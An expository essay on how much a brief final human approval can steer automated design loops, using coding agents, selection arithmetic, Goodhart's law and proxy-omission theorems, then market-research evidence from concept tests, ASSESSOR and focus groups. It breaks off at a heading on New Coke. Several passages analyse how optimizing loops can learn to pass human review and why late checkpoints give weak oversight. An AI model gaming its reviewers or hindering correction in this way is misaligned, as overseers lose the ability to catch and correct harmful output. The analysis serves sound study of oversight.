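# Brief human approval at the end of automated design loops

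## What a final approval is and how much it can steer

Software can now draft a product design, an advert, a program or an AI model, test it, and refine it many times before a person sees it. Often the person only approves or rejects the final result. That keeps a human formally in charge, but it is unclear how much such a late decision can steer what the software makes.

Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, runs a system of this kind overnight. Its engineers use coding agents (AI programs that write and run code on their own) to raise the scores the company uses to evaluate its driving software. An agent studies false negatives, which are cases the software should have caught but missed, then drafts a change, runs experiments, and uses the results to draft the next change. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes the engineer Kai Zhou on a run that began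 at 10 p.m., ended at 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for the morning. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reads before it takes effect. Vorwerck wrote the piece for Anthropic, which sells the agents, and doesn't say how many of these pull requests the engineers reject.

A process like this is a loop that generates candidates, scores them, and uses the scores to generate candidates that score better. A candidate can be a change to code, as it is here, or an advert, a design, an answer or a whole model. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind that improves the training of AI models. Each trial has a hypothesis, an edit to the code, an outcome, and feedback that shapes the next proposal. A separate evaluator determines the outcome, and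 the agent that proposed the edit has no control over it.

The score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Nuro wants cars that drive well, but its agents try to improve numbers from an evaluation suite. The company warns in an advertisement for a research job that automated improvement, done wrong, "optimizes hard against a metric that means nothing".

The morning review is a checkpoint, a stage where a person must approve a candidate before it takes effect. The approver is the person or panel whose judgement counts there. A checkpoint is thin when it comes late, takes little time and offers few options beyond yes or no. Whether Nuro's is thin depends on how the engineer reviews. Someone who reads the code, reruns an experiment and sends the agent back with a different goal does far more than someone who skims three summaries and clicks. In another advertisement,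 Nuro wants proposals that "a skeptical researcher can audit and reject", which implies careful review, but it also wants someone to take the research loop "from assisted to unattended" for a limited class of experiments.

### Why the person ends up at the end

Some earlier design loops relied on a person's judgment in every round. In evolutionary computation, a program varies a population of candidates, keeps those that score best and breeds the next generation from them. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveys about 250 papers, most of them on a version in which a person replaces the scoring formula, because nobody could write a formula for a pleasing picture or a comfortable hearing-aid setting. In one art program, the user picks the images they prefer from a set of 20, and the program breeds 20 more from them. The user repeats this until they are satisfied with an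 image, so their choices steer every generation.

Fatigue limits how many designs a person can judge. Takagi puts the usual maximum at 10 or 20 generations, and each generation can be no larger than what fits on a screen or, with sounds, what a listener can remember. With 20 images per generation, that makes 400 images at most. Seventeen years later, *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) still reports that people tire after relatively few generations.

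To save the user's attention, researchers have asked for human judgement less often. One method in Takagi's survey uses a user's earlier ratings to predict ratings for 200 candidates, then shows the user only the best ten. A system for detecting damage in steel used human judgement at every 100th generation. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) reviews more recent work that fits a model of the designer after each interaction and uses it to score the generations in between. With this approach, the designer loses immediate control, and the model may fit the latest choice too closely or too loosely. All of these methods replace some of the person's judgements with a proxy, and in the extreme case the person judges only once, at the end.

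Human judgment does not have to shrink to a final approval in every field. Takagi points out that many taste-based tasks need few generations, because the user is looking for a region of acceptable results rather than a single best point. But nobody can rate every trial in a search that needs thousands.

A person in that last position can fail in three ways. First, the approver's judgement may not predict the outcome, as when people praise a product they will never buy. Predictive validity means how closely a judgement made beforehand matches the outcome observed later, and where it is low, more diligence at the checkpoint does not help. Second, the loop may have selected its candidates to pass. If approval, or something close to it, feeds the score, the loop will find whatever wins approval, good or bad. Third, the approver may judge well but have no effect, because candidates arrive faster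 than anyone can read them or a superior wants the launch.

### Selection by the loop and by the approver

This estimate of how much the loop and the approver each contribute when nothing has gone wrong assumes that value, score and the approver's opinion all follow the bell curve. Value is measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, with the average candidate at zero. The best of 10,000 random draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. If the loop's score correlates 0.5 with value (1 would be a perfect match, 0 no relation), the loop's pick from 10,000 candidates has on average half that lead in value, which makes it about 1.9 standard deviations better than an average candidate.

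If an equally accurate approver chooses from ten designs that no loop has optimized, the top-rated design will appear, on average, 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean. Half of that advantage is real, so the approver gains about 0.8 standard deviations. With only two designs to choose from, the gain drops below 0.3.

The loop in this example is no more accurate than the approver at scoring designs. It achieves a larger gain because it evaluates a thousand times as many. Its lead grows slowly because, as *Photons = Tokens* (2026) notes, the expected rise in the score is proportional only to the square root of 2 ln N, where N is the number of candidates. Going from 10,000 candidates to a million raises the real gain from 1.9 to 2.4.

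But an approver at the end of a loop usually sees designs that the loop has already selected. If the ten are the top-scoring designs out of 10,000, their average value is already about 1.7, and their scores are so close that the score hardly separates them. The approver can then add only what the score missed. To estimate that gain, we can treat the ten as tied and let r be the correlation, across all designs, between the approver's opinion and the score. With the score held fixed, the covariance between opinion and value falls from 0.5 to 0.5(1 − r), and the spread of the opinions falls from 1 to √(1 − r²). The approver's gain is the 1.54 of a best-of-ten choice times the ratio of that covariance to that spread, which is 0.77 × √((1 − r)/(1 + r)).

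| The ten designs | r | Approver's gain | Approver's share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | any | 0.77 | all |
| Finalists, independent errors | 0.25 | 0.60 | 26% |
| Finalists, largely shared errors | 0.8 | 0.26 | 13% |
| Finalists, identical judgement | 1 | 0 | none |

When r is 0.8, the finalist that the approver picks is worth about 1.9, the same as the loop's top scorer would be without any approval. Errors can easily be shared, because the approver may read the same dashboard that the loop optimizes, or the developers may have fitted the score to the approver's past choices. In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Garrabrant recommends adding a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first's, and using one to optimize and the other to estimate the true value. An approver at the end of a loop is useful roughly to the extent that their errors are independent of those in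 the loop's score.

An approver has even less influence if the loop submits only its top-scoring design and a rejection means falling back on an average one. The top scorer beats the average design in more than 98 runs out of 100, so even an infallible approver, who rejects every top scorer that is worse than average and no others, would raise the average result by less than 0.01 standard deviations. On bell-curve assumptions, a final veto is therefore close to worthless, and the case for it has to rest on what those assumptions leave out.

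### Goodhart's law

Much of what they leave out is known as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people make it a target. In a 1975 remark about monetary policy, Charles Goodhart claimed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025).

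Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, and Garrabrant's post illustrates them with height as a proxy for skill at basketball:

- Regressional: choosing people by height also selects for the part of height that has nothing to do with skill, so a random seven-footer will probably disappoint.
- Extremal: far out on the scale the relation itself breaks down. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
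- Causal: acting on a correlation fails when the cause runs the other way. Practising basketball makes nobody taller.
- Adversarial: players who know the criterion can lie about their height.

The selection arithmetic above includes only the regressional effect. According to *Photons = Tokens*, when the score is value plus independent noise, the real share of any rise in the score is the square of the correlation between score and value. Here that share is a quarter. The loop's winner scores 7.7 above average, in units of the spread of value, and 1.9 of that is real. The score therefore overstates the winner's value, but *Goodhart Taxonomy* still advises choosing the top scorer, as long as no other mechanism is at work, because every lower-scoring option has a lower expected value.

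The advice changes when very large errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of value and error and finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a bell curve. If very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve, and more common than very large values, a higher score among the top scorers goes with a lower value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a benign regime, in which selection keeps helping, from a weak one, in which it becomes useless, and a strong one, in which it does harm.

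A bug in the evaluation can easily produce errors of this size. Suppose one code change in 5,000 triggers a bug that gives it an absurdly high score. Someone who checks 100 random changes has a 2% chance of finding such a change, and will otherwise report that the score tracks quality well. A loop that takes the best of 10,000 will pick one about 86 times in 100. The approver's veto, which added nothing under the bell curve, then becomes the main protection, but only if the approver can see that the winner is nonsense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that designers must validate a proxy under the selection pressure it will guide, because a correlation in a reference sample does not establish that maximizing the proxy maximizes the target. It also cautions that not every proxy turns harmful. Experiments on language models, beginning with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*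 (2022), have measured the effect.

### How much an approval can tell

Selection arithmetic measures what the approver adds to one result. An approval can also guide later work, where the amount of information it carries matters. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of ten equally likely designs carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

Most approvals are far from evenly split between yes and no. Users of one coding tool approve 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The average information in such an answer is −0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 0.03 log₂ 0.03, or 0.19 bits. This is an upper limit, because an answer carries no information about the request if the user clicks without reading. Even at the limit, it takes about 17 such answers to convey as much as a single choice among ten equally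 likely options.

The tired user Takagi describes gives 4.3 bits of information by picking one image out of 20, and up to 86 bits over 20 generations. By this measure, a person inside the loop has several hundred times as much influence as a person who approves once at the end.

A "no" is informative when it is rare. At a rejection rate of 3%, it carries about 5 bits of information, more than a choice among ten options. But it rules out only one candidate and doesn't indicate which of the others would be better. An approver who adds a sentence of reasons or sets a new goal can provide that direction, though the checkpoint is then no longer thin.

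### Catching rare harm

Suppose the approver's only job is to stop harmful designs, and 20 of 1,000 designs are harmful. The approver catches half of the harmful designs and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. The false approval rate, the share of harmful designs that the approver passes, is then 50%.

The reviewer rejects ten of the 20 harmful designs and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so 49 of the 59 rejections are mistaken. Even so, the review roughly halves the share of harmful designs, from 2% of those submitted to 1.1% of the 941 approved. Colleagues whose good work is sent back will notice the mistaken rejections, while the ten harmful designs that were approved may take months to show. Any organization that judges reviewers by complaints will therefore push them towards approving more.

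If a second, equally skilled reviewer made errors independently of the first, the number of harmful designs approved would fall from ten to five, but about 47 more designs would be mistakenly rejected. If both reviewers overlook the same things, the second approves the same ten. A loop that produces ten times as many designs, harmful at the same rate, gets 100 harmful ones approved even if the reviewer stays equally attentive. The 50% catch rate also assumes that designs weren't selected for passing review. Once a loop learns from the reviewer's decisions, the harmful designs that survive will mostly be the kind the reviewer misses, and that rate will no longer apply.

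### When the proxy leaves something out

So far, the score has been a noisy measure of everything that matters. Many real scores instead measure some of what matters precisely and omit the rest. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove what happens when an optimizer keeps increasing such a score without stopping.

In this model, a state of the world has L attributes, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. A machine receives a proxy that covers only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and that rises with each of those it covers. The machine raises the proxy step by step, always within the resource limit, until it reaches the highest value the limit allows. The machine has no hidden aims, and its only connection to the person's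 wishes is the proxy.

If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to improve a measured attribute and get a higher proxy score, so the process would not have settled.

That need not be bad, since an omitted attribute might matter little or its floor might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which it must be bad. The first is that the set of feasible states at least as good as some chosen level is compact, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If this holds and the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, optimizing any such proxy eventually takes total value below any given level. Conversely, without compactness, some proxy and some path avoid the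 loss. When the set is compact, the usual reason is diminishing returns. Each further unit of a measured attribute is worth less or is harder to obtain, until the gain no longer makes up for the loss in the neglected attributes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The designers can measure revenue and, with some effort, engagement, so the proxy is the sum of those two. As an illustration, suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, total value first rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. The system keeps going because the proxy can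 still rise, until revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each, the other two are at zero and total value is 14.1.

So the proxy was a good guide for the first part of the run and a bad one afterwards, and its value didn't show when this changed. The theorem doesn't specify when the change happens. Engineers do stop loops, and a loop that stops early may be entirely beneficial. The loss is also modest here because no attribute can fall below zero; the theorem's unbounded losses require attributes that can fall very far.

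Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the argument by measuring, in bits, how much a proxy conveys about its designer's preferences. They consider fixed objectives that reward outcomes, whatever the means. Under their conditions, such an objective would have to convey an impractically large number of bits for a sufficiently capable agent to pursue it safely. A thousand approvals at 0.19 bits each supply fewer than 200. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software. An agent acting at random does little damage, since even getting a pull request accepted takes considerable skill. Review therefore filters out incompetent agents, but not the competent ones that pose the danger they describe. They propose limiting the agent's capability, and prove that the right limit makes outcomes valuable as well as safe.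 The result assumes that optimizing an arbitrary objective ends far worse than doing nothing, which is plausible for a superintelligent agent but much less so for a loop that tunes adverts.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a different remedy, in which the person intervenes at regular intervals. Each time, the person sees the path so far and either switches the machine off, leaves the proxy alone or replaces it. These checks alone guarantee nothing, because a machine that wrecks an omitted attribute for a small gain on a measured one could do unlimited harm before the next check. Against such a machine, the policy with the best guarantee is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it takes from the omitted attributes only what it needs to raise the measured ones.

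With that assumption, and with smooth and steadily diminishing returns, repeated correction works if the person measures the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the value of a small increase in an attribute divided by the resources it takes. Near the current state, any gain on a proxy made of those attributes is a real gain. The person has to return and choose again before the machine leaves that neighbourhood, so the machine must not change the world faster than people can react, and it must not hinder the correction. If the proxy can include k attributes, the guarantee no longer holds once the k+1 most sensitive attributes have become equally sensitive.

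The same paper describes an alternative in which the machine may not change the omitted attributes. This solves the problem in theory, but it requires protecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

In the recommender example, sensitivity is highest for whichever attribute is scarcest, so it is right to pursue revenue and engagement at first and to stop when all four attributes are level at 5. A person who checks in along the way can stop there and keep a state worth 20, while one who sees only the finished result faces a state worth 14.1. Rejecting that result recovers the original 16 if the person can perceive all four attributes and rejection restores the starting point. If the review shows only revenue and engagement, the person sees their sum rise from 2 to 14.1 and would naturally approve.

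## Concept tests and simulated stores for packaged goods

The arithmetic above used a correlation of 0.5 between the approver's opinion of a design and its value. Makers of packaged goods, the branded food, toiletries and cleaning products sold in supermarkets, have spent decades trying to find out the real figure. They have many failures to learn from. Alexander (2008), in *Learning, Thinking, Buying, Using*, cites estimates that 80% to 95% of new products fail, depending on the industry, and that companies spend $9 billion to $14 billion a year marketing new food products that fail.

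The concept test is an early checkpoint for such a product. Researchers describe or show the product, which may not exist yet, to a sample of consumers and ask how likely they are to buy it. The respondents answer separately, unlike people in a group discussion. Each answer is a purchase intention, a kind of stated preference (what people say they want or would do). Morwitz's *Consumers’ Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (2012) gives a typical wording: "How likely are you to purchase product x in the next y months?" The five possible answers run from "definitely will buy" through "may or may not buy" to "definitely will not buy". In a 1989 study, between 70% and 90% of the clients of market research firms said they regularly used purchase intentions.

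The approver is the manager who reads the results and decides whether enough people will buy the product to justify a launch. But the judgement comes from the respondents, who lose nothing if they are wrong.

### How well intentions predict purchases

Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw pooled earlier research in 1988 and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and action across 87 behaviours. That is close to the 0.5 assumed above, but it measures how well intentions predict which individuals will act, whereas a manager needs to know whether the product that more people intend to buy will sell more.

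Averaging the answers cancels out many individual changes of mind. If 20% of 300 respondents tick "definitely will buy", the sampling error is only about 2.3 percentage points. Averaging does not remove errors that respondents share, for instance when everyone is polite about the product or misjudges an unfamiliar one. The correlation across products could therefore be higher or lower than 0.53.

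Part of the 0.53 may also come from the survey itself, because a person who has just declared an intention is more likely to act on it. Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz tested this in *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* (2005) by comparing consumers who had answered a survey about their intentions with similar consumers who had not. They could not observe the second group's intentions, so they used a model built from the surveyed group's data to estimate what everyone had intended before the survey, then checked how well these estimates matched later purchases. Across three large field studies, the correlation was on average 58% higher in the surveyed group. If the 0.53 were inflated to the same degree, the figure would be about 0.34 for unsurveyed people, who make up nearly all of a product's eventual customers.

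In *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?*, Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta (1997) looked for the factors that make purchase intentions more or less accurate. The version they published in 2007 reports higher correlations between intentions and sales for existing products than for new ones, for durable goods than for non-durable ones, and over short periods than over long ones. A new soap or snack is both new and non-durable, so it belongs to the group with lower correlations in the first two comparisons.

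Alexander's dissertation examines newness in more detail, though with electronics and media services rather than groceries. People who intended to acquire one of 28 products rated it on whether it would let them do new things, whether they would have to change their habits, and how sure they were of its benefits and of the trade-offs between benefits and costs. They rated flat-screen televisions the least new and blogging services the newest. Four months after the first survey, 620 people reported whether they had acquired the products they had meant to get within six months. Their answers covered 1,738 intentions.

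Alexander's model put follow-through at 28% to 37% for flat-screen televisions and 13% to 19% for blogging services. Both ranges are low partly because two of the six months were still to come, though more time might not have raised follow-through for the newest products. Among people who had planned to buy but hadn't yet, the chance of buying rose from month to month for the most familiar products and tended to fall for the newest. Alexander attributes this to people weighing benefits heavily when a purchase is far off and only later noticing the costs and the trouble.

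The evidence for the gap is weaker than those ranges suggest, because the answers concerned only 22 products after Alexander dropped six of middling newness. In a stricter analysis that treated each product as one observation, newness alone had no statistically significant effect. The effect became significant once Alexander adjusted for price and for how many people already owned the product.

### Correcting for overstatement

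Forecasters correct for overstated purchase intentions using conversion rates from earlier products. If one in three people who said they would buy those products did so, a forecaster might divide stated demand by three. But the rate varies between products. One fitted to flat-screen televisions would have overstated demand for blogging services about twofold, so the correction's accuracy depends on how closely the new product resembles the earlier ones.

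For a product already on the market, forecasters can base the correction on how people's past purchase intentions compared with what they bought. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000) tested four ways of doing this in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*. One subtracts last period's bias from this period's average answer. If respondents last year gave an average probability of 30% of buying a car and 20% of them bought one, the bias is 10 points, so an average answer of 33% this year becomes a forecast of 23%.

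Another method groups people by their survey answers and applies each group's past purchase rate. This counts buyers whom the simplest reading of a survey misses. If 10 of 100 people intend to buy and 40% of them do, that makes four sales. If 7% of the other 90 buy, that makes about six more. Armstrong and colleagues note that in many studies most purchases come from people who had reported no plans to buy.

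All four methods beat a plain extrapolation of past sales in every data set. The data covered French and American car buyers and American subscribers to wireless telephone services. An equal-weighted combination of the four methods cut the extrapolation's error by about a third. In the French sample, where about 20% bought a car in a given year, extrapolation missed the true share by 0.66 percentage points on average, and the combined forecast missed it by about 0.46.

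This is the best evidence against dismissing stated intentions altogether, but the only earlier study to make the comparison found the opposite. In that 1997 study, Lee, Elango and Schnaars concluded that buying intentions gave very little help in predicting sales of cars and houses. Armstrong and colleagues applied each team's approach to the other team's data. Whichever approach they used, intentions always did better on their own data and always did worse on the 1997 data. They suspect the problem was the 1997 study's survey, which offered only "yes", "no" and "maybe" as answers and didn't follow up to see what respondents had bought. In their own data, the survey and sales figures came from the same people, so asking about intentions could have inflated the match. They checked this for wireless services with sales data from other households, and intentions still did better.

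So purchase intentions can carry information that past sales lack. But all four methods need past sales of the same product, and products in concept tests usually have none. Armstrong and colleagues also decline to extend their result to new products.

### When people have to pay

Economists have studied overstatement by comparing what people say they would pay with what they pay when the purchase is real. The gap is called hypothetical bias. One common way to find the real amount is a lottery. A participant names the most they would pay for a product, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If that price is no higher than the participant's figure, the participant must buy the product at the drawn price. The best strategy is to be truthful, because naming too much could mean overpaying and naming too little could mean missing a bargain.

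Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies that measured both hypothetical and real willingness to pay for the same product or service. On average, the hypothetical amount was 21% higher. For a typical study that asks for the price directly, they predict a bias of 9% for convenience goods, which are cheap and bought without much searching, and 28% for speciality goods, which people search hard for. Indirect methods, in which researchers infer what people would pay from their choices among products with different features and prices, add roughly ten percentage points to the bias. This surprised Schmidt and Bijmolt because marketing textbooks recommend indirect methods as more realistic.

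*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, an older review by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, covers public as well as private goods. In 83 observations from 28 studies, the median ratio of hypothetical to actual value was 1.35. A few extreme ratios, the largest of them 25, raised the mean to 2.60. In the review's simplest model, the bias grows with the amount stated. A stated value of $10 is about right, while one of $32.50 is about twice the actual value.

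The two reviews differ on the causes. Murphy and colleagues found more bias in studies of students, though they could not separate this from the effect of group settings such as laboratories. Schmidt and Bijmolt found less bias in studies of students. Studies that compared two answers from the same person showed a smaller bias in the first review and a larger one in the second. Neither review therefore gives a manager a dependable correction for a particular product, but both suggest that the bias is mild for supermarket products.

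Schmidt and Bijmolt also found no larger bias for innovations, which seems to contradict Alexander. The difference probably lies in what happens between the question and the purchase. In a pricing experiment, the real product is on offer and only the payment is missing. Alexander's respondents had to remember a product for months, find it and still want it. Respondents in most concept tests face the same steps, and the packaged-goods companies wanted a test closer to a real shop.

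### The simulated store

The established way to get closer was a test market, a slow and expensive process in which the company sells the product in a few cities before deciding on a national launch. In 1972 Cal Hodock, the market research director at Gillette, asked Glen Urban of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a system that could predict the result of a test market before it took place. According to *New Product Modeling* (Urban, 1996), Hodock wanted each forecast within three months and for less than $25,000. Urban said it was impossible. Gillette then gave Urban and a colleague, Alvin Silk, $40,000 to look into it, and their work led to a system named ASSESSOR.

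Researchers running ASSESSOR recruit shoppers, for instance in a shopping mall, and ask which brands they know, use and prefer. The shoppers see adverts for the new product and its rivals. They then enter a small mock store with some money to spend, and the researchers record who buys the new product. Anyone who leaves without it gets a free sample, so everybody can use it at home. Some weeks later, an interviewer telephones to ask about their preferences again and offer them a chance to buy more.

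This replaces a question about buying with an actual choice. Economists call what such choices seem to show a revealed preference, though whether purchases really show what people want is a separate dispute. The mock store is still artificial, because everyone in it has just seen the advert and the product is certain to be on the shelf. ASSESSOR's formula corrects for that. As the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Assessor Model for Simulated Test Markets* sets out, it first estimates how many people will ever try the product:

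Trial = FKD + CU − (FKD × CU)

F is the share of people who would try the product if everyone knew of it and every shop stocked it. This figure comes from purchases in the mock store. K is the share of the market that will become aware of the product, and D is the share of shops that will carry it. C is the share of people who will receive a free sample, and U is the chance that someone who receives one uses it. The last term avoids double-counting people who both buy the product and use a sample.

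The second part estimates s, the new brand's long-run share of these people's purchases. Let a be the chance that someone who last bought a rival brand switches to the new one, and b the chance that someone who last bought the new brand switches away. The share is stable when equal numbers switch in each direction, so (1 − s)a = sb. This gives s = a/(a + b), and the forecast market share is trial multiplied by s.

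Suppose 30% of shoppers buy the product in the mock store, and the company expects 70% awareness and a place in 80% of shops. It also expects a fifth of the market to get a sample and half of those people to use it. Trial is then 0.168 + 0.10 − 0.017, or about 25%. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.4, triers make a fifth of their purchases from the new brand, and its market share is 5.0%. If the advertising reaches only 50% of the market instead of 70%, the forecast drops to 4.2%, even with the same results from the mock store.

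ASSESSOR makes a second forecast from the brand preferences people report before and after using the product. A statistical model converts each person's preferences into purchase probabilities. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn describe how the two models draw on the surveys, the simulated shopping and the managers' judgement. A large disagreement between the forecasts is a warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both forecasts depend on the same shoppers in the same mock store.

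### How accurate the forecasts were

*Pre-Test-Market Models* (1983), by Urban and Gerald Katz, compares ASSESSOR's forecasts with the market shares that products later achieved in test markets. The standard deviation of the difference was 1.99 share points. It fell to 1.12 when Urban and Katz used the levels of awareness, distribution and sampling that the companies had achieved instead of those they had planned.

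That correction removes about two thirds of the squared error. Most of the error therefore came from companies falling short of the marketing plan or exceeding it, and only about a third came from everything else, including misjudging shoppers. But a manager who has to decide before the test market doesn't yet know how well the plan will be carried out, so the uncorrected error is the relevant one. Suppose a product needs a certain share to be profitable and the forecast is one percentage point above it. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the product will still fall short about 31% of the time with the uncorrected error, compared with 19% with the corrected one.

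ASSESSOR passed 63% of the products it tested, and 66% of those then succeeded in test market. To measure how much the screen helped, we also need to know how often the rejected products would have succeeded. That rate is hard to establish for any screen, because companies seldom pay to test a product that has just failed, and those they do test are probably special cases. If the products that went on to test market were typical of those that passed, the two published percentages still limit how much the screen could have helped.

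| Success rate of rejected products, if tested | Success rate with no screen | Gain from the screen | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42% | 24 points | 37% |
| 10% | 45% | 21 points | 39% |
| 30% | 53% | 13 points | 45% |
| 66% | 66% | none | 63% |

Even in the best case, more than a third of the products that were going to fail got through. This may be acceptable for a screen that costs little and comes before an expensive test. If a test market costs $1 million and a simulated one costs $25,000, stopping 37 products in every 100 saves an average of $345,000 per product screened, after paying for the screen. But if a tenth of the rejected products would have succeeded, the company also loses 3.7 successes per 100 products screened, and the saving disappears if each success is worth more than about $9.3 million.

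Urban and Katz did a similar calculation and found that the forecast was worth more than it cost in a typical case. They still recommended using both the simulated and the real test market in all but exceptional situations. The real test market catches many of the bad products that pass the simulated one.

### The suppliers' own figures

The people who validated ASSESSOR had also developed or sold it. Katz worked for Management Decision Systems, the company that ran the tests for clients. *The ASSESSOR Pre-Test Market Evaluation System* (Urban, Katz and colleagues, 1983) reports that the company had applied ASSESSOR to 450 products, and that ASSESSOR had helped reduce the failure rate in test market by almost half and saved 100 client firms an estimated $120 million. That is about $267,000 per product.

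Screening alone is unlikely to explain the claim that failures fell by "almost a half". On the validation figures, 34% of approved products failed. If every rejected product would also have failed, the failure rate without the screen would have been 58%, so screening reduced it by 42%. If any rejected products would have succeeded, the reduction was smaller. Screening could therefore just about explain "almost a half" if it rejected hardly any products that would have succeeded. Otherwise, the comparison must be with a different set of products, or some of the improvement came from companies using the test to fix products before launch, for which ASSESSOR gave them diagnostic information.

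Suppliers still advertise accuracy figures that need context. In an undated text in Quirk's, a trade publication for market researchers, one supplier claims that its Launch AI model predicts the performance of new products with 81% accuracy, identifying failures at 80% and successes at 83%. According to the same text, 15% of new products reach its "success" category, so predicting failure every time would be right 85% of the time.

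The model can still be useful. If the supplier's figures hold for 1,000 new products, 150 of which would succeed, the model passes about 125 of the successes and 170 of the failures. About 42% of the approved products would then succeed, nearly three times the starting rate of 15%. A buyer learns much more from that figure than from the 81%, and would learn even more from a test on products launched after the supplier finished building the model.

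### Buyers who favour failures

ASSESSOR's formula treats every shopper's purchase as a sign that a product will succeed. Anderson, Lin, Simester and Tucker found a reason to doubt this in *Harbingers of Failure* (2015), a study of purchases at a convenience store chain. Some customers reliably bought new products that later failed. The more of a new product these customers bought early on, the less likely it was to survive, and their repeat purchases were a particularly bad sign. The researchers could identify these customers in advance by their earlier purchases of failed products, or by their tendency to buy existing products that few others bought.

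These customers have unusual tastes, so a sample that happens to contain many of them will make a niche product look popular. They are not lying or careless, and they spend their own money, so neither payment nor a realistic shelf would correct the error. Once a company knows who they are, it can treat their approval as evidence that a product will sell poorly.

### A correct forecast that changed nothing

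In the 1980s, with funding from General Motors' Buick division, Urban adapted ASSESSOR to cars, which had no test markets. His team showed consumers an early production-line version of a car and forecast its sales. In 1986 the team predicted that a new, smaller Buick Riviera would sell half as many cars as the old model, while the company hoped for twice as many. Buick launched the car anyway, and sales fell to 40% of the old level.

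The managers may have had a reason other than vanity for ignoring the forecast. They told Urban that by the time a car reached its first production version, the company had already spent most of the money. It could not recover that money by stopping, so going ahead was almost always more profitable. Buick could learn from an accurate test at that stage that a bad year was coming, but canceling the car would still be the worse choice.

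Mock stores and experiments in which people really pay both need a finished product. When a company can still change its plans cheaply, it often has only a product description and a question answered on a five-point scale. From 1990 onwards, Urban addressed this by having consumers explore an interactive on-screen simulation of a future car market before the company committed to production. The work began with electric vehicles at General Motors, and Urban called the early results encouraging.

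## Focus groups and the launch of New Coke

Respondents in concept tests and mock stores answer or choose alone. In a focus group, a moderator leads a discussion among six to eight people, so members hear what others think before they answer.

The method grew out of radio research during the Second World War. Listeners in a studio pressed a green button when they liked something in a broadcast and a red one when they didn't, and an interviewer then asked about their reactions. The sociologists Robert Merton and Patricia Kendall described the technique in 1946 as the focused interview. An interviewer who has already analysed the broadcast tries to learn which parts people responded to, where the effects differed from those expected, how unusual subgroups reacted, and how the effects came about. The aim is to find possible explanations for people's reactions, not to forecast sales.

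Armstrong (2004), in *When Should You Use Focus Groups?*, warns companies against using focus group results as evidence. Managers who watch a few vivid speakers tend to generalise from them, so Armstrong would rather keep managers away from the sessions and follow up with surveys or interviews.

### What a discussion adds

Many research firms recommended focus groups because members could build on each other's ideas. Griffin and Hauser (1991) checked this in *The Voice of the Customer* with data from an office equipment project, for which a research firm had run eight two-hour focus groups and nine one-hour individual interviews. Six analysts listed 230 customer needs from the transcripts, and two other researchers recorded who had voiced each one.

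A single one-hour interview brought out 33% of the needs on average. Two interviews brought out 51%, against 50% for one two-hour group, and four brought out 72%, against 67% for two groups. Group discussion therefore showed no sign of bringing out more needs than the same number of hours of interviews. If the group had eight members, it used 16 hours of customers' time to bring out about as many needs as two interviews did in two hours.

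*Focus versus nominal group interviews* describes an experiment in which groups whose members had little contact with each other while thinking of ideas suggested significantly more improvements to a service than ordinary focus groups did. Both comparisons count needs or ideas, so they don't show how well either method predicts what people will buy.

What a company learns also depends on who reads the transcripts. In another of Griffin and Hauser's studies, on picnic baskets, coolers and similar products, seven analysts or teams read the same 30 interviews. On average, each found 54% of the customer needs, and the one specialist in such research was near the bottom of the range.

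Discussion also changes opinions. Armstrong describes group members joining a bandwagon once one view emerges, and keeping unusual opinions to themselves. *Focus Group Composition in Heterogeneous Populations* (Deis, 2013) lists the usual precautions, which are to recruit people who resemble one another and to have moderators restrain those who dominate. Both are based on the assumption that members' influence on one another is an error. Armstrong allows an exception for products that other people see, such as clothes and cars, because buyers' peers influence them in real life too. This exception might not seem to apply to cola.

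### How Coca-Cola tested its new formula

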